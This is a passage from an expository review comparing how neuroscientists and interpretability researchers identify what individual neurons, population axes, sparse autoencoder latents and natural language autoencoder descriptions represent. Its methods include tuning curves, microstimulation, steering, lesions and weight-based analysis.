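Here M is the direction of the reach and θ is the angle between M and the cell's preferred direction. One cell had b = 17.4 and k = 17.3 spikes per second. It fired at about 35 spikes per second for reaches in its preferred direction and almost not at all for reaches in the opposite direction. Reaches 60 degrees from the preferred direction form a cone, and the cell fired at about 26 spikes per second for all of them, so its firing rate alone can't identify the direction of the reach.

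To combine the cells, Georgopoulos and colleagues drew an arrow for each one along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate. If the rate fell below b, the arrow pointed the opposite way. Adding the arrows gives the population vector

$$P(M) = \sum_i \big[d_i(M) - b_i\big]\,C_i$$

where C_i is a vector of length one along cell i's preferred direction. The actual reach was generally within the 95% confidence cone around P.

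The method works exactly if the N preferred directions are evenly spread and every cell has the same k. Since cos θ is then C_i·M, the sum becomes

$$P(M) = k\sum_i C_i\,(C_i\cdot M) = \frac{Nk}{3}\,M$$

If the cells' preferred directions cluster, they bias the population vector toward the cluster, much as correlated noise biases a spike-triggered average. Computing the vector also requires every cell's preferred direction, so a researcher still has to measure tuning one cell at a time.

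Face cells in monkeys have a similar code. Chang and Tsao found that these cells encode a face's identity along about 50 axes, with each neuron responding in proportion to the face's position along its own axis. Karantzas and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that each V4 neuron with a raised baseline also has an axis, running from the images that suppress it to those that excite it. Nobody yet knows whether V4 neurons share a small set of such axes, as face cells do.

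Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex are hard to label because they have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects. When the team removed each neuron's average preference for a variable, a decoder could still read that variable from the population. The activity also occupied fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that mixed selectivity helped with the task.

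A small example shows how mixtures can help. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose a downstream neuron should respond when exactly one of them is present. No weighted sum of A and B is 1 in those two cases and 0 in the others. With a third neuron that responds to the combination AB, the weighted sum

$$A + B - 2AB$$

does the job. A researcher might dismiss the AB neuron as a muddle, but the readout depends on it.

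In *The neuronal implementation of representational geometry in primate prefrontal cortex* (2023), Lin, Nieder and Jacob describe the rise of a "population doctrine" that has drawn attention away from single neurons. Its supporters study the geometry of a population's activity, meaning the distances between its responses to different stimuli or tasks.

Lindsey and Issa, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, give evidence that this geometry matters. They used recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys viewing 64 objects in varying poses and against varying backgrounds. They rotated the objects' average responses in the data so that differences between objects overlapped more with variation from pose and background. Average firing rates and the overall covariance stayed the same, but a decoder became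 much worse at identifying the object. A list of each site's preferred images would not show how these two kinds of variation overlap.

Some work combines both views. A talk abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes neurons in the premotor cortex that had very different firing patterns but all encoded the same decision variable. Each neuron had its own tuning curve, which related its firing to the state of the whole population instead of to a property of the stimulus.

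### The rotation argument

The central argument against single units needs only two neurons. Let A be how strongly an image shows a face and B how strongly it shows a house, each from 0 to 1. The neurons' responses are

$$n_1 = \frac{A+B}{\sqrt2} \qquad n_2 = \frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}$$

This is the 45-degree rotation described at the start, which makes both neurons look mixed. Nothing is lost, because a simple weighted sum recovers each feature:

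$$A = \frac{n_1+n_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad B = \frac{n_1-n_2}{\sqrt2}$$

A search for the image that maximizes n₁ produces a face together with a house, from which the experimenter learns little about how the two are represented. The search on n₂ is more misleading because it produces a face without a house. The neuron then looks like a clean face detector, although houses lower its response as much as faces raise it. If the experimenter instead maximizes the sum that recovers A, the search produces a face, and the presence of a house makes no difference.

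The same problem arises with any number of neurons. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, writes a recording as the product ZV, where Z holds the strengths of some underlying factors over time and V holds each neuron's weights on those factors. For any rotation matrix R,

$$(ZR)(R^{T}V) = ZV$$

because R times its transpose is the identity matrix. The rotated factors fit the data exactly as well as the originals, so choosing between them requires a further assumption. Principal component analysis chooses the axes with the most variance. Sparse component analysis looks for axes on which most values are near zero.

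Sparsity favors the face and house axes if faces and houses never appear together. For an image of a face or a house alone, the absolute values of A and B add up to 1, while those of n₁ and n₂ add up to 1.41. For an image that shows both, the totals are 2 and 1.41. If a fraction q of the images show both and the rest show one, the average total is 1 + q on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones, so sparsity favors the rotated axes once q exceeds 0.41. Which axes seem right can therefore depend on which stimuli the experimenter showed, just as a corpus in which all the French text is about cooking can produce a misleading label.

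### Why some axes are privileged

Rotation can cause information to be lost when each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. Suppose n₁ and n₂ each pass through a ReLU. An image of a house alone has A = 0 and B = 1, so n₂ is −0.71 and the ReLU sets it to zero. The next layer receives (0.71, 0). A faint face with a faint house, A = B = 0.5, also produces (0.71, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the two images. If one neuron represented A and the other B, the ReLU would change nothing, because neither value is ever negative.

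For this reason, some axes may be privileged: a network does better when its neurons line up with them. If so, separately trained networks should tend to have similar neurons, not just similar geometry. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found this consistency between individuals' brains, between networks with different designs, and between networks and brains. They also report that the shared axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

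In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether these axes improve performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network at a given layer and others for avoiding them. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate, and the gap grew with depth. This fits the theory, but matching a trained network also guides the new one toward useful features, and avoiding one may interfere with learning. Either effect could explain part of the gap.

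Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that neurons must line up under certain conditions. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's values, taken before the nonlinearity, into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network matches a unit in the other, apart from a scaling factor. The theorem covers pairs of networks that are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. If the first network solves the task with a loss of at most ε, the share of its units in the earlier layer that have a match is at least

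$$\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

where d is the number of units in the layer and m(ε) is the smallest number whose nonlinearity the task requires. If a layer has 512 units and the task needs at least 400 of them, at least 78% must match. The proof for ReLUs relies on the kink in a unit's output where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so the two networks need their kinks in the same places.

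Real networks are never exactly aligned, and Yamins and Nayebi also develop approximate versions of the result. But a privileged axis doesn't have to represent anything simple, since two networks could satisfy the theorem with exactly the same polysemantic neurons.

Physical limits may also lead the brain to favor some axes. Lin and colleagues note that a cortical neuron has room for roughly 10,000 connections, while a region such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons. A downstream cell therefore can't compute an arbitrary weighted sum over the whole region, and would do better to read features that a few neurons carry strongly.

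To look for such features, they analyzed 467 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember a number of dots despite a distracting second number. Strongly responding neurons clustered along three axes, whereas if the axes were arbitrary, the neurons' weights should look equally spread in every direction. One axis was active while the monkey saw the dots, one while it remembered them, and one when the memory recovered after the distraction. In comparison datasets with the same geometry but random weights, the best axes were less sparse and their activity overlapped more in time. Different neurons therefore carried the memory at different stages, which the geometry alone would not have shown.

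In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) found agreement between networks and brains at the level of populations. They compared more than 200,000 principal components from many vision networks with brain scans of eight people. Most components were specific to one network, but a few appeared in nearly all of them and matched the brain well. Keeping fewer than ten of these components per network barely changed that network's similarity to the brain. Chen and Bonner didn't test whether individual neurons lined up with the shared components, so their result is compatible with the work on privileged axes.

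### From neurons to latents

Interpretability researchers have had much the same dispute. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers first hoped that individual neurons and attention heads would be the right units, but many later turned to SAE latents because of polysemantic neurons.

The rotation argument is stronger for a language model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, than for its feed-forward neurons. Each feed-forward neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the neurons' axes are privileged. No such function acts separately on each entry of the residual stream, so researchers have little reason to expect individual entries to mean anything. Many SAEs read from the residual stream for this reason.

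SAE latents resemble the neurons in Barlow's account in some ways. Only a tiny share of a dictionary's latents are active at a time, and many correspond to something about as complex as a word. The weak, unrelated activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent also fit his fifth dogma, in which only strong activity indicates certainty. But Barlow proposed sparse activity as a fact about the brain, whereas latents are sparse because the SAE's training objective enforces it. Their sparsity is therefore not evidence that the model itself works this way, especially as SAEs also find readable latents in random networks.

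Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler parts). Earlier work had shown that latents can split as an SAE's dictionary grows. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents to it from a larger SAE. A latent that improves the reconstruction captures something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. In a comparison of two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction was considerably worse where the phrase activated that latent.

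Larger dictionaries can also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each color and shape, and a larger one could use nine, including one for "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each feature has a strength of 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2. A combined latent needs an activity of only

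$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$$

so the sparsity penalty favors it, even if the model treats color and shape independently. An experimenter who finds that the "blue square" latent ignores blue circles has learned something about the dictionary, and perhaps nothing about how the model represents blue.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 latents. The parts of the direction for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

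The evidence that smaller SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that latents are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent could share parts with the latents for other scientists and still have a component of its own. The study also covered only two models and no very large SAEs. Even so, a label clearly applies to a latent in a particular dictionary, and a researcher should check whether it still holds in dictionaries of other sizes before treating it as a fact about the model. Latents let researchers study one unit at a time again, but so far researchers haven't found a single correct set of them.

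SAE latents can be useful without being canonical. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used latents to predict brain scans of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. Readable latents helped them identify a group of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) that responded to content about people. This finding doesn't require the brain to use the same axes as the SAE.

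### Many latents on one curve

Some quantities have no natural set of axes at all. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructed the days of the week as a cycle. An idealized version places day j on a circle, with Monday as day 0:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\;\sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

A unit that encodes the first coordinate has a value of 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday. Its tuning curve is tidy, but telling Tuesday from Sunday requires the second coordinate. Rotating the axes could make the first unit peak on Thursday without changing the circle. Cosine-tuned cells in the motor cortex have the same ambiguity, and in both cases reading several units together resolves it.

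An SAE may cover the circle with seven latents, one for each day. A smaller dictionary might use one latent for weekdays and one for the weekend, while a larger one might separate "Monday" in a calendar from "Monday" in a song title. None of these numbers is the true number of features, just as the ten latents that track character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't mean that the model distinguishes ten line lengths. Each latent's preferred stimulus gives one point on the curve. To find the curve's shape, the experimenter has to sweep the variable and examine all the activations together.

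### Choosing stimuli for more than one unit

An experimenter who isn't sure which axes matter should prefer data that they can analyze again along new ones. Noise experiments are well suited to this. Let n_i be the response of unit i and let v_i be the weights of some readout. Then

$$E\Big[x\sum_i v_i n_i\Big] = \sum_i v_i\,E[x\,n_i]$$

so the response-weighted average for the readout, before dividing by the mean response, is the same weighted sum of the units' own averages. Tuning curves combine in the same way. For an SAE latent this applies to the value before the ReLU. A sweep done today can therefore give approximate tuning curves for a dictionary that somebody trains next year, provided the experimenter has kept the model's average activations.

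The preferred stimulus for a combination of neurons can't be inferred from each neuron's own preferred stimulus. Suppose that image P produces responses of (10, 0) in two neurons, Q produces (0, 10) and R produces (6, 6). P and Q are the best images for the individual neurons, but R produces the largest summed response. A search can look for the preferred stimulus of any direction in the neurons' response space, but each direction needs its own search.

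| Method | Must the experimenter choose a direction first? | Version for many units |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and averaging | No | Combine the units' averages |
| Parametric sweep | No, only a stimulus variable | Combine the tuning curves, or plot the average activations as a curve |
| Corpus search | Not if they keep all the activations | Rank the same text along a new direction |
| Iso-response contour | Yes | Hold a readout constant instead of one unit |
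| Preferred-stimulus search | Yes | Match a whole activation pattern, or use a population objective |

Storing the activations from one layer of a model is practical. With 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, ten million tokens take about 82 gigabytes.

Feature visualization can also target a pattern of activity across a layer. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) collected a layer's activations for about a million photographs and used standard statistical methods to find the main directions of variation. They then picked points along each direction and optimized an image to reproduce the activation pattern at each point. On a set of artificial filters that varied in stripe width, angle and phase, independent component analysis recovered all three variables, but principal component analysis missed the angle.

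The same approach found the expected variables in the first two layers of InceptionV1. Dey and colleagues had to judge by eye what changed along each direction, and they warn that people notice the changes they expect. They could check their results against earlier studies of individual neurons, which wouldn't be possible in an unstudied layer.

During a recording from many neurons, the experimenter usually can't find one image that is best for all of them. Cowley, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Stimulus Selection for Optimizing Neural Population Responses*, developed a method called Adept that chooses images for the whole population. It uses features from a deep network to predict how the neurons will respond to images they haven't yet seen, then shows the image that scores highest on a population objective. One possible objective is

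$$F(x) = |r(x)| + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|r(x)-r(x_j)|$$

where r(x) is the list of predicted responses and x₁ to x_n are the images already shown. The first term rewards strong responses, and the second rewards responses unlike the earlier ones. In the example above, if the experimenter has already shown P, then Q scores 24.1, R scores 15.7 and P scores 10. The method would choose Q next, whereas a search for the first neuron's preferred stimulus would stay near P.

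In a live experiment on macaque V4, Adept's images raised the average response by 20% over randomly chosen natural images and produced more varied responses. A 20% increase is modest compared with what a search can achieve for one neuron, but the same images had to work for every recorded neuron. The greater variety may be more useful than the higher average, because an experimenter can only find the directions along which a population's activity varies if the stimuli make it vary along them.

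## What stimulus and response leave out

The methods described so far, for single units and for populations, show what makes units active but not what the rest of the brain or network does with that activity.

*Just looking* (Gershman, 2021) recounts how Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's V1 for hours without finding an effective stimulus, until it fired as they slid a glass slide into place. The edge of the slide had cast a faint moving line on the retina. Cells like this one became known as edge detectors, yet some of them fire less when the edge extends beyond the receptive field, which is unexpected for an edge detector. In 1999, Rao and Ballard trained a simple network to predict its visual input and found units with both properties. They explained that the cells signal prediction errors, and that a long edge is easy to predict from its surroundings. The two accounts assign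 the cell different functions, and knowing how downstream cells use its signal would help decide between them.

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder separately determines the direction d that it contributes. If that direction went straight to the output, a latent with activation z would change the score of token t by

$$\Delta \ell_t = z\,(u_t\cdot d)$$

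where u_t is the list of weights the model uses to score that token. Showing the model text reveals z but says nothing about u_t·d. In practice, later layers also transform the direction, so its full effect is harder to calculate.

Jones and Kording (2019) argue that neuroscientists want to know how neurons mediate between stimulus and behavior, and talk as if they already know, even though most of their tools can't show it.

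### Microstimulation

In microstimulation, an experimenter makes neurons fire by passing a small current through an electrode. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome used it in the middle temporal area (MT) of monkeys, where neurons respond most to motion in a preferred direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe the experiment alongside earlier ones on the same task. The monkey watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the others at random, and reported with an eye movement which of two opposite directions it had seen. Recordings had already shown that many single MT neurons distinguished the directions about as well as the monkey did. But the monkey might still have been relying on other neurons, a possibility that microstimulation could test.

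Neighboring MT neurons usually share a preferred direction, so a weak current can activate a group with similar tuning. The team placed the dots in the group's receptive field and matched the dots' speed and axis of motion to the neurons' preferences. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10 microamps while the dots were visible. If the monkey judged direction from these neurons, the current should have made the monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often.

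The effect can be expressed in units of the stimulus. Let c be the percentage of dots moving together, positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one, and let S be 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others. A logistic model of the monkey's choices is

$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta c+\gamma S)}}$$

so the current has the same effect as adding γ/β to c. At one site, this was equivalent to 7.7% more of the dots moving in the preferred direction, and at another to 20.1%.

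The current had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it biased choices toward the site's preferred direction. If each significant effect had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 going toward the preferred direction would have been about 1 in 35 million. Stimulating two sites that had opposite preferences and were only 250 micrometers apart biased choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the site's receptive field, which is evidence that the current did not simply push the monkeys toward one eye movement.

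However, animals do not always use neurons tuned to a feature when judging that feature. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, Cicmil and Krug (2015) review several cases in which stimulating tuned neurons failed to change some judgments. MT neurons also respond to depth, and stimulating them biased coarse judgments of depth but not fine ones, even though some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' fine judgments. In a neighboring area, neurons respond both to visual motion and to signals from the balance organs about where the animal is heading. Stimulating them changed judgments based on vision but not those based on balance, perhaps because their tuning to balance signals was weak. Researchers publish fewer negative results than positive ones, so nobody knows how common such cases are.

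### Adding a feature's direction

The closest equivalent in a language model is steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it is running. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) writes the operation in its common form,

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where h is the original activation vector and α is the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Suppression differs from removal, which subtracts only what the latent contributes, zd. If the latent is off, removal changes nothing, while a negative α pushes the model away from the feature's direction.

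Steering is more precise than microstimulation because it can target a direction spread over thousands of neurons, and the researcher can compare runs that are otherwise identical. But choosing the strength is difficult with both methods. Cicmil and Krug note that raising the current in MT to 80 microamps eliminated the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task. *Many Are My Names* (2026) sets the strength to plus or minus twice a latent's peak activation in a corpus, which is far outside the latent's usual range, so some of the effects may never occur in ordinary use.

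The monkeys also had only two possible answers, and the experimenters knew in advance which one the current should favor. A language model can write anything, and a researcher who reads the output with a label in mind may find support for it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that researchers often treat a successful steering experiment as confirmation of a label, and asks whether the output might fit the label at one steering strength but not another.

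### Selectivity and importance

In image networks, researchers first studied this gap by removing units. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), measured how strongly each unit preferred one category of image. The usual index is

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favorite category and μ_rest is its mean for all the others. A unit with means of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. They then silenced units and measured how much the network's performance fell. If a selective unit does the work of recognizing its category, silencing it should do more damage than silencing an unselective one.

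In networks trained on small color photographs, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428. Nearly all of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The result is therefore better evidence that selectivity fails to predict importance than that selective units are unimportant.

Silencing one unit at a time can also hide what a unit does. If a network's output depends on the larger of two identical units' activations, silencing either unit changes nothing, but silencing both destroys the output. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites one study that silenced many units together and found selectivity somewhat beneficial, and another that found orientation-selective units more important than other units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalized selectivity during training instead of silencing units. *Towards falsifiable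 interpretability research* (2020) summarizes their finding that networks do not need class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse.

These results concern selectivity for whole categories, such as "dog". A curve detector would score low on an index of category selectivity because curves appear in images of many categories, but it may still respond to curves very reliably and be very important to how the network works.

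### Describing a feature by its output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels based on activating text with two kinds based on the model's output in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. For the first output-based kind, they multiplied a feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, then gave a language model the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Computing these scores takes a single matrix multiplication and no input text. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 random passages and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

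One feature was active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made words related to war more likely. Together, these observations suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would have revealed alone.

They tested every label in two ways:

- **Input:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation.
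- **Output:** The original model wrote text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified. The label passed if a judge matched it to the right set of texts, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

For SAE latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with about 55% to 57% for the output-based labels. The order reversed on the input test, where, for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating text passed 86% of the time and the output-based ones passed 71% and 74%. Labels that combined the sources generally did best on both tests. The output test is noisy, and the input test is lenient because a label can pass even if only one of the five sentences activates the feature.

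Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output label was a more general version of the input label or described a complementary aspect. Since they left out latents with failed labels, the share with no clear relation may be higher than 13% across all latents.

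A latent's effect on the model's output can also help researchers find stimuli that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens that those latents promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. This shows that the latents can activate, but it's weak evidence that they mean anything in normal text.

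#### Which features steer well

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the text the model generates when the latent is amplified. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The analysis covers only residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 models.

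Depth may be part of the reason. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected latents that were active more often on a task than on neutral text, then discarded those with almost no effect on the output. In a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining latents in layer 20 failed to steer the model at any strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. A latent's effects can also be more complicated than a single label suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that changing one latent related to a fact, such as a city's country, could move the output along several directions at once.

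What activated a latent matched its effect on behavior more closely in a self-driving model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits to camera images that should make a car stop. Latents that became more active after such an edit also tended to increase braking when researchers amplified them. The comparison used the latents most responsive to each edit and a single measure of behavior, so it leaves less room for disagreement than open-ended text does.

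### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

These methods can't be checked against a known correct answer in a brain, so Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on.

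They first disabled transistors one at a time. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Losing some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might.

Tuning curves were misleading too. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that both the transistors' activity and the pixel's brightness changed between stages of the game, the same confound as in the French recipes.

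The methods did recover some real signals. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They also tested which regions' activity predicted that of others, and found some true connections but missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the registers. None of the analyses revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a circuit that adds them, or how logic gates make up that circuit.

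#### What critics replied

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some neuroscientists at a workshop praised the idea, while others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because brains are far more redundant than the chip, behave variably and rewire themselves as they learn. Only some of these differences apply to a trained language model, which often has redundant parts but runs with fixed weights and responds almost identically each time it gets the same input.

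Gershman grants that other algorithms might have revealed how the chip works, but says the failure should worry neuroscientists until someone demonstrates one that does. He also argues that an algorithm can't replace theory, because researchers recognize a pattern as meaningful only if they already have a concept for it.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objects that Jonas and Kording left out direct stimulation. An experimenter who could set a small circuit's inputs and read its output could work out that it was an adder. For two eight-bit numbers, there are only 65,536 pairs to try. But the experimenter would first have to know where the adder begins and ends, and nobody knows whether the brain has such modules.

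The study also contained almost no stimulus design. The games only started up, and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that simpler programs might have isolated parts of the computation. The results therefore bear more on recording and lesions during complex natural behavior than on controlled sweeps. Even a perfect sweep would have limits. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) points out that reproducing a system's inputs and outputs captures which function it computes but not how.

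#### Functions with known answers

Researchers can test automated interpreters in a similar way, using functions they have built themselves. In the FIND benchmark, which Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model describes functions of numbers or text, some of which have added noise or behave differently for some inputs. An agent that could choose its own inputs sometimes worked out a function's structure, but the descriptions tended to capture the overall behavior and miss local details.

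Such details are easy to miss. Suppose a function returns 2x + 1 for numbers from 0 to 100, except between 40 and 41, where it returns zero. Fifty random inputs have about a 61% chance of all missing the exception. MAIA's artificial test units also have the advantage of a known answer, but in both tests that answer covers only how a function responds to inputs. A high score shows that an interpreter designs good stimuli, but not that it could work out what a unit does inside a larger network.

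### Reading the weights

In an artificial network, researchers can look up every weight and work out what a unit computes. Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who had measured the tuning of InceptionV1's curve detectors, later traced how earlier units combine to produce them. They then wrote weights by hand for a small network that detects curves in the same way. This is a demanding test of their account, because a mistaken one would probably produce a network that doesn't work.

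Neurophysiologists rarely have this option. Maps of neural wiring don't yet show what each connection does. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of their chip, which let them simulate the chip but didn't explain how it worked.

Large language models have too many connections to read one by one. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by training SAEs so that few latents on one side of a layer affect any given latent on the other. It measures the effects with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives:

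$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i^{\text{out}}}{\partial z_j^{\text{in}}}$$

In the table of derivatives, entry J_ij is how much output latent i would change if input latent j rose slightly. Training favors tables in which most entries are close to zero. The tables were sparser for trained language models than for the same models with random weights, while average label scores often failed to distinguish the two. The latents at both ends of a sparse connection still need labels, and the derivatives depend on the model's input text.

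*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* splits a model's computation into paths from input to output, plus a remainder. Some paths can be summarized as tables of which words tend to follow which. The method needs no input text, but a path that looks important in the weights may matter little in use. If a token adds 5 to a latent whose offset is −20, the latent stays off unless other inputs supply another 15. To measure how often they do, we have to run text through the model.

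In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden finds a linear map that reproduces a model's output for a single input with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method writes each operation as A(x)x and holds A(x) fixed at its value for that input. A nearly perfect fit at one input does not predict the response to another. For example, the function x² equals 3 times x at x = 3, so the map "multiply by 3" gives exactly 9 there, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16.

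### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also read a model's activations directly. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the matrix that produces token scores, skipping the later layers. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a version called the Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives to account for those layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a straightforward upgrade, but notes that it finds the variables a model represents and reveals little about how the model computes them.

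Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce whole descriptions instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short English text t. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimizes as

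$$E\big[\,1-\cos(\mathrm{AR}(t),\,h)\,\big]$$

where AR(t) is the reconstruction. The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. An NLA resembles an SAE with English in place of the list of latents, so it needs no separate labeling step.

The developers tested whether the descriptions were useful by giving them to automated agents that had to discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that after light additional training of the original model, an NLA still reconstructed activations well, and that descriptions of sums and differences of activations reflected word analogies.

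Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because the text can carry information in other ways. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, and explained about 80% of the variance in the activations. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source, without a description, explained 64%. Much of the score could therefore come from quotation, although the researchers didn't consider this a major problem because of the autoencoder's results on other evaluations.

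The first stage of training is another reason for caution. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training was unstable when both halves began as exact copies of the original model. The developers therefore first trained them on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation. This may have taught the verbalizer to write plausible summaries that include details the activation doesn't contain.

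Stimulus tests are a good way to catch such errors. Suppose an NLA describes an activation from a French recipe as "instructions for cooking, in French". A researcher can give the model an English recipe and a French legal text, then check whether the description changes in language for the first and in subject for the second. To test whether the model uses the language information, the researcher can change "French" to "English" in the description, convert the edited description back into an activation and substitute it for the original. If the model continues the recipe in English, the description captured something that affects the model's behavior. If it continues in French, the word "French" may have been wrong, or the model may be getting the language from other tokens.
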